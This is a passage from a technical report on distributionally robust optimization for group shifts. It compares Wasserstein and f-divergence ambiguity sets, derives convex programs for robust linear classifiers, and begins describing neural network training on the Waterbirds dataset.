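In the example with groups A and B and radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the best model jumps from θ = 0 to θ = 0.7 once the adversary can put more than half the weight on B. A total variation limit of ρ lets B's weight rise from 0.1 to 0.1 + ρ, so the jump happens at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.4 itself, every θ from 0 to 0.7 has the same worst-case loss of 0.8.

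With two groups, every distance on the weights restricts B's weight to an interval, so the choice of distance affects only the radius at which the jump occurs. That radius is 0.51 for KL and 1.78 for χ².

Limiting the weights makes sense when there is some evidence about future proportions. For example, a hospital's records may show that the share of patients over 80 has never moved by more than a few percentage points in a year. Jo and colleagues accept a finite ρ in such cases, although their experiments leave the weights free. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, by Jung, Lee and colleagues, limits the weights with an f-divergence and uses Wasserstein balls inside the groups.

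Even when the radius is based on an accurate forecast of the group proportions, the adversary may have a lot of freedom. Suppose that the overall share of waterbirds stays as it is in the Waterbirds training set, but each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. The total variation between the old and new weights is 0.45. A ball of this radius around the old weights also lets the adversary put 46 per cent of the weight on waterbirds on land, although their actual share after the change is 12 per cent.

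### Moving data inside a group

Inside a group, the adversary should be able to produce data that the sample does not contain. Wasserstein distances allow this because they measure how far probability mass has to travel. A transport plan γ from P to Q specifies how much mass goes from each point z to each point z′. Formally, γ is a joint distribution of z and z′ whose marginals are P and Q. With a transport cost c(z, z′) for each pair of points, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

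W_p(Q, P) = inf_γ ( E_γ[c(z, z′)^p] )^{1/p}

Order 1 gives the smallest possible average distance. Order 2 squares the distances before averaging, then takes the square root, so long moves count for more. Order infinity gives the smallest possible length of the longest move, ignoring moves of zero mass.

If all of a group's probability mass is at one point, moving a tenth of it by 3 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 for order 1, 0.95 for order 2 and 3 for order infinity. For the same radius, the order-infinity ball lies inside the order-2 ball, which lies inside the order-1 ball.

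Jo and colleagues choose order infinity because it is convenient to compute with. Since no mass can travel further than ε, the adversary can treat each example separately and move it to the worst point within that distance. A result that they take from Staib and Jegelka (2017) makes this precise:

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_∞(Q, P) ≤ ε } = E_P[ sup { ℓ(θ; z′) : c(z, z′) ≤ ε } ]

The left side is a search over distributions, while the right side is a search only over points. With orders 1 and 2, the examples share a budget, so the adversary can leave most of them unchanged and use the whole budget on a few.

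### An example with two data points

Suppose half of a group's data lies at 0 and half at 1, the loss is z², and the radius is 0.5. The expected loss on the data themselves is 0.5. The worst cases differ widely:

| Ball of radius 0.5 | Worst distribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5 per cent at 0, 95 per cent at 1 | 0.95 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | half at 0.5, half at 1.5 | 1.25 |
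| Wasserstein, order 2 | half at 0, half at 1.71 | 1.46 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | a vanishing share, sent ever further away | no upper limit |

With order infinity, both points move 0.5 away from zero, and the expected loss is ½(0.25) + ½(2.25) = 1.25.

With order 2, the adversary can move the data by an average squared distance of at most 0.25. Moving the point at 1 raises the loss more than moving the point at 0, so the adversary moves only the half of the data at 1. That half can move by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which gives an expected loss of ½(1.71)² ≈ 1.46. No distribution in the ball has a larger one, because the triangle inequality limits the square root of the expected loss to √0.5 + 0.5 ≈ 1.21, and 1.21² ≈ 1.46.

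With order 1, the adversary takes a share p of the data from the point at 1 and moves it a distance of 0.5/p. The average movement over all the data is 0.5, whatever p is. The expected loss is

½ − p + p(1 + 0.5/p)² = 1.5 + 0.25/p

For p = 0.1 this is 4, for p = 0.01 it is 26.5, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. The loss rises with the square of the distance, but moving data uses up the budget only in proportion to the distance, so the adversary can raise the loss more by moving less data further.

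This problem disappears if the loss grows no faster than the distance to the power p. With the loss |z| instead of z², all three orders give a worst case of 1.0. The loss |x − θ| in the A/B example behaves the same way, so that example's answers hold for every order. The loss also can't be infinite if the data have a limited range, as pixel values do, but a few extreme images can still dominate the worst case in a ball of order 1.

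With KL, by contrast, the adversary can only change the weights on the two points. The expected loss equals the weight on the point at 1, so it cannot exceed 1 at any radius. The KL radius of 0.5 is also not on the same scale as the other radii, because switching the data from metres to centimetres multiplies the Wasserstein distances by 100 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

### Which divergences can only reweight the sample

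Moving any mass to a point outside the sample makes the ratio of new to old probability infinite there. Kuhn and colleagues show that if φ(s) grows faster than linearly in s, the divergence becomes infinite too, so every distribution in a ball of finite radius is a reweighting of the sample. KL and Pearson χ² meet this condition.

Jo and colleagues reject f-divergences, including total variation, inside groups for this reason. The objection is wrong for total variation in general, because its φ grows only in proportion to s, so moving a share r of the data to entirely new points gives a distance of exactly r. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a review of the field by Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), distinguishes "suppressing" scenarios, which means giving them zero probability, from "popping" new ones. Total variation allows both, while KL allows only suppression. Kuhn and colleagues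 observe that many papers use a restricted version of total variation that forbids new points, which may explain the confusion.

But total variation is still a poor choice inside a group, because it ignores how far the new points are from the old ones. Replacing a tenth of the waterbirds with gulls gives the same total variation distance as replacing them with random noise. In the example with data at 0 and 1, a total variation radius of 0.5 lets the adversary move half of the data anywhere, so the expected loss has no upper limit.

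KL with its arguments swapped, sometimes called Burg entropy, also lets the adversary put mass on new points. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compared it with a Wasserstein ball in numerical examples. The worst-case distribution under Burg entropy fell into disconnected pieces. Gao and Kleywegt, who were proposing the Wasserstein approach, judged the Wasserstein worst case more realistic. Their result fits the reasoning above, since neither total variation nor Burg entropy uses the distance between points.

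Reweighting also limits the guarantee, because the ball may not contain the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that if the true distribution has a density, a KL ball around a sample contains it with probability zero. Every distribution in the KL ball puts all its probability on the sample points, to which a distribution with a density gives none. A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution because Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart points are, so two distributions can be close without sharing any points.

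The worst-case loss over a ball can be a valid bound even if the ball does not contain the true distribution, which weakens this argument. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Lam (2019) for the swapped version of KL. If the ball's radius shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the worst-case loss over the ball gives an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss, and for large samples this bound is the tightest of its kind. The result covers sampling error but not a change in the data between training and use.

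A simpler reason to prefer moving examples to reweighting them is that a KL ball inside each group adds nothing to the objective when a large neural network fits the training set perfectly. Group DRO gained little without regularisation for the same reason. A Wasserstein ball still has an effect as long as the loss rises somewhere near a training example.

### What reweighting protects and movement does not

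f-divergences are useful when a group contains a smaller group that nobody has labelled. Suppose a group has 100 examples, and an unlabelled subgroup makes up ten of them. One model has a loss of 0.1 on the other 90 and 2.0 on these ten, for an average of 0.29. A second model has losses of 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 0.32. If small movements of the examples add about 0.05 to the loss everywhere, a Wasserstein ball leads to values of 0.34 and 0.37 and favours the first model. If instead the adversary can put all the weight on the worst tenth of the examples, the values are 2.0 and 0.5, and the second model wins easily.

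Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst part of the sample, corresponds to an f-divergence that limits the factor by which an example's weight can grow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) describes exactly which subgroups CVaR covers. For m examples, the average of the n largest losses is the highest average loss over all subsets of n examples. For the 56 waterbirds on land and n = 8, training on CVaR therefore protects all 1.4 billion possible subgroups of eight images, including any that consist of a single rare species.

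The smooth f-divergences, including KL and χ², have a similar but milder effect. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for small radii, the rise in expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss across the sample. In the example with data at 0 and 1, a χ² radius of r adds 0.5√r to the expected loss, up to the maximum of 1. These divergences therefore favour models that do about equally well on all examples.

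This protection has a drawback when some labels are wrong. A landbird labelled as a waterbird is likely to have a high loss, so it will often be among the eight worst images, and the adversary treats it the same way as a correctly labelled image of a rare species.

A Wasserstein ball of order infinity offers this protection only if the subgroups lie close together. In the example with data at 0 and 1, the half of the data at 0 cannot reach 1 with a radius of 0.5, so the balance between the two points cannot change. A ball of order 1 with the same radius allows the change, because moving that half from 0 to 1 shifts the data by exactly 0.5 on average.

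The Waterbirds dataset shows when each kind of protection is relevant. Its original training images of waterbirds on land include both waterfowl and seabirds, so a population with more seabirds is a reweighting of the sample, and a KL ball can contain it. In Jo and colleagues' modified version, this group has only five kinds of waterfowl in training, such as mallards and mergansers, and only seabirds at test time. Reweighting those training images cannot add seabirds such as albatrosses, so a KL ball around them cannot contain the test population.

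### The price of moving a point

The transport cost determines which changes count as small. Kuhn and colleagues require only that it is never negative, is zero when a point stays where it is, and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Almost any cost meets these requirements, so the statistical theory gives little help in choosing one.

Euclidean distance between pixel values, the obvious choice for images, is often a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Suppose an image of 100 by 100 pixels has alternating black (0) and white (1) vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 10,000 pixels, a distance of 100. In any image of this size with the same pixel range, painting over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is a distance of at most 10, even if the patch contains the beak that identifies a bird.

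Jo and colleagues instead measure distance between features. They pass each image through the network and take the output z(x) of the layer before the last, a list of numbers on which the final classification depends. Their cost is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

Two pictures of a mallard in different positions can then be close together even though their pixels differ greatly, if the network has learned to represent them similarly.

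The infinite distance between examples with different labels prevents the adversary from changing labels. Without it, the adversary could relabel an unchanged image of a duck as a landbird, and training would penalize the model for a correct answer. Every group in these experiments has a single label, so the restriction excludes only changes that would violate the group's definition. These include labelling errors and changes in how people assign labels. Jian and Yang use a finite distance between labels because they train on human preferences, which are often noisy.

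The cost does not restrict the spurious attribute in the same way. The features of a waterbird on land may move towards those of a waterbird on water if the distance is small enough. This matters only when the movement raises the loss, because making an example easier does not help the adversary.

A cost based on learned features also depends on the model being tested. Doubling all of a network's features and halving the weights in its last layer leaves its predictions unchanged, but a ball with the same radius then allows only half as much movement relative to the features. A radius of 0.5 in one network is therefore not comparable with the same radius in another, or in the same network earlier in training.

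Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, object more broadly that an ambiguity set based on distances between distributions may guard against changes that hardly affect the loss of any model under consideration. They review attempts to fix this by learning the transport cost from data, and propose dropping transport costs altogether. Their set contains the distributions that raise the expected loss of every possible model by at most ε, subject to a limit on how spread out the data are. This makes the radius ε easier to interpret, but a model's worst-case loss can then exceed its average training loss by at most ε, even if its loss would rise steeply under a plausible change.

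### Can a small ball contain a new species?

Jo and colleagues' main example of a within-group shift is the change from waterfowl to seabirds, so it matters whether a ball of moderate size can include it. Suppose each seabird image is at a distance of 2 from every waterfowl image, and the radius is 0.5. With order 1, a quarter of the group can turn into seabirds, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. With order 2, the share falls to one sixteenth, because (1/16) × 2² = 0.5². With order infinity, no seabirds can appear.

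Under order infinity, which Jo and colleagues use, the ball contains the shifted group only if waterfowl and seabirds can be paired so that every pair is within the radius. Such a pairing is implausible for pixels. For learned features, it depends on the network. If the network represents a gull almost exactly like a duck, the gull lies inside a small ball, but the network probably classifies it correctly anyway. The ball makes a difference when the gull's features are close to a duck's but fall on the wrong side of the class boundary.

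Training with a ball that contains no seabirds may still improve accuracy on them. Training against small movements discourages the loss from rising steeply near the training examples, which pushes the boundary between classes away from those examples. The model may then classify the gull correctly even though it lies well outside the ball. The guarantee of distributionally robust optimisation does not cover this improvement, so it has to be tested empirically, and a good result on seabirds does not show that the ambiguity set contained them.

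### Group DRO from a single ball

Chen, Shi and Soh have found a single ball that does exactly what Group DRO does, at least when all groups have the same size. This challenges one argument for treating groups separately, which is that a single ball cannot express group shifts without becoming far too large.

Their ball uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which can compare distributions on two unrelated spaces. No cost exists for moving a point from one space to the other, so the distance compares the distances within each space instead. A transport plan γ pairs points x in one space with points y in the other. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the smallest value, over all plans, of

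Σ (d(x, x′) − d(y, y′))² γ(x, y) γ(x′, y′)

where the sum runs over all choices of two pairs. It is zero when the plan preserves every distance.

To recover Group DRO for groups of n examples each, they make the following choices:

- The centre of the ball is a uniform distribution on n abstract points, all at a distance of 1 from one another.
- Two different training examples are at a distance of 1 if they belong to the same group and 2 if they do not.
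- The radius is zero.

With a radius of zero, the ball contains only exact copies of the central distribution. Each copy consists of n different training examples with equal weights, all at a distance of 1 from one another. Examples from different groups are at a distance of 2, so all n must come from one group. Since each group has exactly n members, the copy is the whole group. The ball therefore contains only the group samples, and the worst-case loss over it is the highest group loss.

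In an example with two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}, equal weights on a and b are at distance zero from the centre. Equal weights on a and c are at a squared distance of 0.5, because a and c are 2 apart instead of 1, so these weights lie outside the ball.

The group labels affect the problem only through the distances between examples. If every pair of examples is at distance 1, the same construction allows every subset of n examples, and the problem becomes CVaR.

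So the claim that a single ball cannot express group shifts holds for the usual balls around the training distribution, but not for every distance and centre. This does not make the nested set redundant. The equal-size result does not apply to Waterbirds, whose groups have very different sizes. The construction also uses a fixed, finite list of examples, here the training examples, which the adversary can only reweight. Even with a larger radius, it could never add a gull that is not on the list.

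Computing a Gromov–Wasserstein distance is also NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Chen, Shi and Soh replace the problem with an easier one that gives an upper bound, and they test it on spaces of 10 and 14 points.

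## Convex programs for linear models

For a linear classifier, the worst-case problem over infinitely many distributions reduces to a finite convex program that a standard solver can solve to global optimality. Duality turns each robust group loss into a formula with one extra variable, and the program then needs only one further constraint per group.

### Putting a price on movement

Consider a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the sample z₁, z₂, … of group g. The adversary chooses where the mass of each example goes, and the average transport cost cannot exceed ε_g. Now replace this limit with a price: the adversary may move mass any distance but pays λ for each unit of transport cost. Each example then has its own best destination, whatever happens to the others, and the robust group loss becomes

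R_g(θ) = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λε_g + (1/n_g) Σᵢ sup_{z′} [ℓ(θ; z′) − λc(z′, zᵢ)] }

One direction of this equality is easy to prove. For any distribution in the ball and any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the expected loss equals the expected value of ℓ − λc plus λ times the average of c. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λε_g. So every λ gives an upper bound on the robust group loss, and minimizing over λ gives the tightest of these bounds.

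Strong duality, which says that the tightest bound is exact, is harder to prove. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data, when the possible data form a closed convex set. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, state a more general version. It requires a positive radius and a loss with a finite expectation at the centre of the ball, but neither convexity nor concavity. For a distance of order p, the same formula holds with the cost and the radius raised to the power p.

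The earlier example with data at 0 and 1, loss z² and radius 0.5 shows how λ works. With order 2, the squared radius is 0.25. For λ > 1, the example at 0 stays where it is, the example at 1 moves to λ/(λ − 1), and the expression in braces equals

0.25λ + ½ · λ/(λ − 1)

Its minimum is at λ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, where the example at 1 moves to 1.71 and the worst-case loss is 1.46, as before. The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the squared radius, so adding 0.01 to the squared radius raises the loss by about 0.024. With order 1, z² eventually outgrows λ|z − zᵢ| for any λ, which is why that worst case had no upper limit.

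### When the worst case is a norm penalty

The formula becomes much simpler if the loss is convex in the data, the inputs can take any value and the distance has order 1. Let L(θ) be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, meaning its steepest slope as the data move. If λ is at least L(θ), moving an example never pays, so each supremum is just the loss at the original example. If λ is smaller, there is a direction in which the loss eventually rises faster than the cost. A convex loss keeps rising at least that fast, so the supremum is infinite. The best price is therefore L(θ) itself:

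R_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + ε_g L(θ)

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this for a single ball. The right-hand side is still an upper bound if the inputs have a limited range or the loss is Lipschitz but not convex.

They also give an example in which no distribution attains the worst case. All the data lie at 0 and the loss is max(0, z − 1), so moving the data by less than 1 has no effect. The worst-case loss still equals the radius ε, however small ε is. The adversary can move a share 1/k of the mass to the point kε. Once kε exceeds 1, this gives an expected loss of ε − 1/k, which approaches ε as k grows but never reaches it. The penalty of order 1 thus guards against a tiny share of extreme outliers as well as small changes to every example.

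If L(θ) is the same for every model, as in the A/B example, the penalty is a constant. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that training against a single ball then gives the same solutions as ERM at any radius.

### The complete program for the hinge loss

A linear classifier predicts the label y = 1 if w·x + b is positive and y = −1 otherwise. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

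It is zero when the score w·x + b has the right sign and is at least 1 in size, and it grows linearly otherwise. If the transport cost is a norm ‖x − x′‖ on the inputs and label changes are forbidden, the steepest slope is the dual norm ‖w‖_*. This is the largest value that w·u can take when u has length 1. With free group weights, the nested problem is then

minimise t over w, b and t, subject to, for every group g,

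(1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + ε_g‖w‖_* ≤ t

We derived this program for this report by applying the published single-ball theorem to each group and combining the results through the decomposition of the nested set. It is convex because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex in the weights.

To hand it to a solver, introduce a number sᵢ for each example and one number λ for the norm:

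- (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} sᵢ + ε_gλ ≤ t for every group
- sᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every example
- ‖w‖_* ≤ λ

All the constraints except the last are linear. The type of program therefore depends on the norm that measures movement:

| Norm for moving inputs | Dual norm on w | Program |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, the sum of absolute changes | largest absolute weight | Linear |
| ℓ∞, the largest absolute change | sum of absolute weights | Linear |
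| ℓ2, Euclidean distance | Euclidean length | Second-order cone |

A second-order cone program adds constraints to a linear program, each keeping the Euclidean length of one linear expression below another linear expression. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the program would have 9,590 constraints for the hinge losses and four for the groups, plus those for the norm. Increasing the radius changes the program's coefficients but not its size.

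The solver also returns the adversary's group weights, which are the multipliers of the group constraints. Each multiplier measures how much t would rise if that group's loss rose slightly. The multipliers sum to one, and a group whose constraint has slack gets a weight of zero.

### Equal radii add only a penalty

If every group has the same radius ε, the term ε‖w‖_* appears in every constraint and leaves the maximum:

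max_g [H_g(w, b) + ε‖w‖_*] = max_g H_g(w, b) + ε‖w‖_*

where H_g is the average hinge loss of group g. The nested problem is then Group DRO plus a norm penalty. Limiting the group weights does not change this, because they still sum to one.

For linear models, this means that ordinary regularised Group DRO already protects against changes within groups. Let w* be the nonzero solution of Group DRO with the penalty μ‖w‖₂² and no penalty on b. At w*, this penalty has the same gradient as 2μ‖w*‖₂ times the norm ‖w‖₂. Since the problem is convex, w* also solves the nested problem with Euclidean transport and a common radius of 2μ‖w*‖₂. This gives the ℓ2 penalty an exact meaning for linear models, but the equivalence does not extend to the large networks in which Group DRO needed a strong ℓ2 penalty.

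With group weights β, the total penalty is (Σ_g β_gε_g)‖w‖_*. When the radii ε_g differ between groups, the strength of this penalty depends on which groups determine the worst case.

In a small example of this effect, the examples with label 1 form group P and all lie at x = 1, while those with label −1 form group N and all lie at x = −1. The decision boundary is the point where wx + b = 0.

| Training | w | b | Boundary | Worst-case loss |
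|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | any w ≥ 1 | between 1 − w and w − 1 | anywhere between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Nested, radius 0.3 for both groups | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Nested, radius 0.5 for P and 0.1 for N | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.2 | 0.42 |

Group DRO has many solutions because both groups are easy to classify, and some of these solutions put the boundary very close to group P. Using the same radius for both groups puts the boundary midway between them. The unequal radii move it away from P, the group whose distribution is less certain. At that solution, both constraints hold with equality, and the adversary puts 79 per cent of the weight on P.

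Replacing the balls with unequal constants would not have this effect. Adding 0.5 to P's loss and 0.1 to N's leaves the classifiers in the first row optimal, because P's loss is already at its minimum of zero.

### Limiting how far each example moves

With a Wasserstein distance of order infinity, the worst movement of each example lowers its score in the right direction by ε_g‖w‖_*, so the robust group loss is

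R_g(w, b) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε_g‖w‖_*)

The penalty is now inside the hinge. In the program passed to the solver, ε_gλ moves from the group constraint to the constraint on each sᵢ. The same norms as before give linear and second-order cone programs. This nested form is again derived here, and it follows directly from the published identity for balls of order infinity.

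The position of the penalty affects the loss on examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. Suppose yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is 0.5 for one example and 3 for another, and ε_g‖w‖_* is 0.4. With order 1, the average hinge loss rises from 0.25 to 0.65. With order infinity, the first example's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second's stays at zero, so the average is 0.45.

If a linear boundary separates the classes and is further than ε_g from every example in each group g, a large enough w brings the whole objective to zero. In the example with groups P and N and radii of 0.5 and 0.1, any boundary between −0.9 and 0.5 meets this condition. The ball rules out boundaries too close to the data but does not rank the rest. With equal radii, the objective is also no longer Group DRO plus a penalty, because the hinge loss can stay at zero for some examples despite the penalty and rise for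 others.

Order 2 suits squared error. For a linear regression with error y − w·x − b and fixed labels, the robust loss of a group is

(RMSE_g + ε_g‖w‖_*)²

where RMSE_g is the root of the group's mean squared error. The triangle inequality shows that the loss cannot be higher, and the adversary reaches it by moving each example in proportion to its error. With free weights, minimising the largest of these squares is the same as minimising the largest value of RMSE_g + ε_g‖w‖_*. This is a second-order cone program for all the norms in the table above, because a root mean square is a Euclidean length.

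### Limited group weights

When ρ limits the group weights, the objective uses a second dual variable instead of the largest robust group loss. This report derives the formulas below by applying the same kind of duality argument to the nested problem.

For the KL divergence, let the adversary pay η for each unit of divergence from the training proportions α. The best weights are proportional to α_g exp(R_g/η), and substituting them gives

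sup_β Σ_g β_gR_g = inf_{η > 0} { ηρ + η log Σ_g α_g exp(R_g/η) }

The second term is a smooth version of the maximum. It approaches the largest R_g as η falls to zero and the α-weighted average as η grows. In the earlier example with four equal groups and a KL radius of 0.28, η is about 0.4, so each extra 0.1 of loss multiplies a group's weight by about 1.28.

For total variation, write M for the largest robust group loss. Then

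sup_β Σ_g β_gR_g = min_{η ≥ 0} { ηρ + Σ_g α_g max(R_g, M − η) }

The adversary empties the groups whose loss is more than η below the maximum. With losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, equal proportions and ρ = 0.3, the best η is 0.6. The first term is then 0.18 and the second is 0.50, which add up to the 0.68 found earlier.

Both formulas are convex in the model parameters and η together, so the training problem remains a single minimisation. Total variation adds one new variable per group, which must be at least R_g and at least M − η. These constraints are linear, so a linear program remains linear. The KL formula needs exponential-cone constraints, which require a modern conic solver. If the solver handles only linear programs, total variation is the practical choice.

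### Uncertain labels

Unlike the models so far, the one in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel, 2024) lets the adversary change labels. The distance between two examples is ‖x − x′‖, plus a constant κ if their labels differ. With κ = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can change up to a tenth of the labels if it leaves the inputs unchanged.

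Their classifier computes a linear score for each class. The loss is zero if the correct class beats every other class by at least 1, and otherwise it is the largest shortfall. For a single ball of order 1 and unbounded inputs, they obtain an exact program with these constraints:

- sᵢ is at least the loss of example i with its own label.
- For every other label, sᵢ is at least the loss with that label minus λκ.
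- λ is at least the dual norm of the difference between the weight vectors of any two classes.

The objective is λε plus the average of the sᵢ. When κ is infinite, the constraints for changed labels disappear and the program reduces to the norm-penalised support vector machine. As in the binary case, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ transport give linear programs, while the ℓ2 norm gives quadratic constraints.

The nested version derived here gives each group its own λ_g and requires λ_gε_g plus the group's average sᵢ to be at most t. The groups need separate values because raising λ_g increases λ_gε_g but reduces the adversary's gain from changing labels, and groups can differ in which effect is larger. So with uncertain labels, equal radii no longer reduce the problem to Group DRO plus a common norm penalty.

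The experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues give little reason to add label uncertainty by default. Their linear model with label uncertainty was 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the norm-penalised version on three datasets, 0.1 points less accurate on a fourth and 2.1 points less accurate on AI4I, a dataset of machine-fault records. They report the best result over all settings, which were 20 combinations of ε and κ for the robust model but only five values of ε for the penalised one. This difference favours the robust model and could account for gains of this size.

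The AI4I test also involves a between-group shift. Healthy machines made up 92.5 per cent of the training set, while the test set had equal numbers from every class. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the labels in AI4I are reliable, which would make their model too cautious. But none of the models they compared treats the classes as groups with uncertain proportions, even though the test changed those proportions.

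### Inputs with a limited range

Some features, such as pixel values and ages, are bounded, but the simple norm penalty does not account for this. Suppose there is a single example at x = 2 with label 1, a classifier with w = 1 and b = 0, and a radius of 0.3. If x can take any value, the robust hinge loss is 0.3. If x must lie between −1 and 2, the adversary does best by moving a tenth of the probability mass to −1, where the hinge loss is 2, so the robust loss is 0.2.

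Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an exact program for inputs limited by linear inequalities Cx ≤ d when the loss is a maximum of linear functions, as the hinge loss is. Applied to each group, it requires

- λ_gε_g + (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} sᵢ ≤ t for every group
- sᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + γᵢ·(d − Cxᵢ) and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every example
- ‖Cᵀγᵢ + yᵢw‖_* ≤ λ_g and γᵢ ≥ 0 for every example

The vector γᵢ has one entry per inequality and accounts for how far example i can still move before it reaches each limit. Setting every γᵢ to zero gives back the program for unbounded inputs. This grouped version, like the nested programs above, is derived in this report.

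The exact program can be very large. With 1,000 inputs, each limited above and below, every example needs 2,000 extra numbers, or about 9.6 million for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. The simpler program is still valid because its ambiguity set contains the exact one, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out for their own model. Any error therefore overestimates the risk, but its size can differ from group to group. A group whose examples lie close to the limits may look riskier than it is and receive too much weight.

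### Shallow networks and other non-convex models

These exact programs extend at most to neural networks with one hidden layer, and only after a change in what the ball surrounds. Each neuron computes max(0, v·x) for some weights v, so it is active for some inputs and inactive for others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) builds on a method that lists possible activity patterns before training. For each pattern, it copies the input if the neuron is active and replaces it with zeros otherwise. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights, and further linear constraints keep those weights consistent with the patterns on the training data.

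With absolute error as the loss, the single-ball theorem applies to these expanded inputs and gives a linear program for ℓ1 transport and a program with a quadratic norm constraint for ℓ2. Replacing the average loss with one constraint per group would give a nested version of the same type. Pallage and Lesage-Landry report that open-source solvers were fairly fast with fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 examples.

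However, the guarantee applies to the expanded inputs, and distances between them can differ greatly from distances between the original inputs. For example, if a neuron's pattern depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive, the expansion copies (0.01, 10) but replaces (−0.01, 10) with zeros. The original inputs are 0.02 apart, while the expanded inputs are at least 10 apart. A ball of radius 1 around the first expanded input therefore does not contain the second, and it contains many vectors that no real input could produce.

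For deeper networks, strong duality still holds for any fixed model under the conditions that Kharitenko and colleagues state, but the convex computation no longer works. The search for each example's worst destination can have many local maxima, and the outer minimisation over the parameters is not convex. An upper bound on the network's steepest slope still gives an upper bound on the robust group loss, but simple bounds on the slope can be far too large to be useful.

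Training can be hard even when the loss is convex or concave in the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the loss is the minimum of several linear functions, computing the worst case for a fixed decision is a convex problem, but choosing the best decision generally is not. The hinge loss avoids this difficulty because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the data for a fixed model and linear in the model for fixed data.

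Extra structure in the ambiguity set can also make the reduction fail. Kharitenko and colleagues study sets in which several quantities must be independent draws from one uncertain distribution. In one of their examples, this distribution has a mean square of at most ρ and the loss is half the squared difference between two draws. The worst-case expected loss is ρ. Dropping the independence requirement makes the problem convex but raises the worst-case expected loss to 2ρ.

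### Finding the worst case without a large program

Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, argue that exact programs become slow because they introduce many extra variables. They instead compute the worst-case distribution directly for a given model. The examples interact only through the shared transport budget, so the adversary only has to divide that budget among them. Small separate problems then determine where each example goes.

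For a sample of N examples, there is a worst-case distribution of this kind with at most N + 1 points. The adversary moves each example as a whole, except that it may split one between two places. Researchers already knew this bound, but the general program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can return up to KN points when the loss is a maximum of K functions. For the 56 waterbirds on land and the hinge loss, where K = 2, the limits are 57 and 112 points. A list of 57 moved examples is short enough for a person to check whether the changes are plausible.

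The full algorithm alternates between computing the worst-case distribution for the current model and updating the model by a gradient step against that distribution. The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold can require a hundred times as many rounds. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee report that the method significantly outperformed reformulations solved with state-of-the-art solvers. Their main results exclude the combination of order 1, hinge loss and unbounded inputs, where a worst-case distribution may not exist. They treat such cases separately.

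The nested set fits this approach because its groups have separate budgets. An algorithm can find each group's worst distribution independently, compare their losses and then choose the group weights. When the group weights are free and the model is fixed, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst group g, so the worst distribution in the whole nested set has at most n_g + 1 points.

The distribution that is hardest when the model can adapt to it is usually more complicated. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee prove that for a single ball it needs at most N + n + 1 or KN points, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of model parameters. With several groups, it may also have to mix them. In the example with groups P and N, a distribution made up of P alone would let the model predict the label 1 everywhere and incur no loss.

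## Training neural networks against both shifts

Deep networks have no exact program like those for linear models, so training against the nested ambiguity set alternates between three small updates. The first moves the data to raise the loss, the second shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and the third adjusts the model. Jo and colleagues move the features in the network's last hidden layer and limit the distance moved, while Konti and colleagues move the inputs and penalize the distance.

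### Moving features within a fixed radius

In each round, Jo and colleagues' algorithm picks a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draws an example (x, y) from it. Write z(x) for the example's features, which are the input to the last layer, and ℓ(z, y) for the loss when the features are z. The three updates are:

1. **Perturb the data.** Take one gradient step that raises the loss, z′ = z(x) + η_z ∇_z ℓ(z(x), y). If z′ is further than ε_g from z(x), pull it back to that distance.
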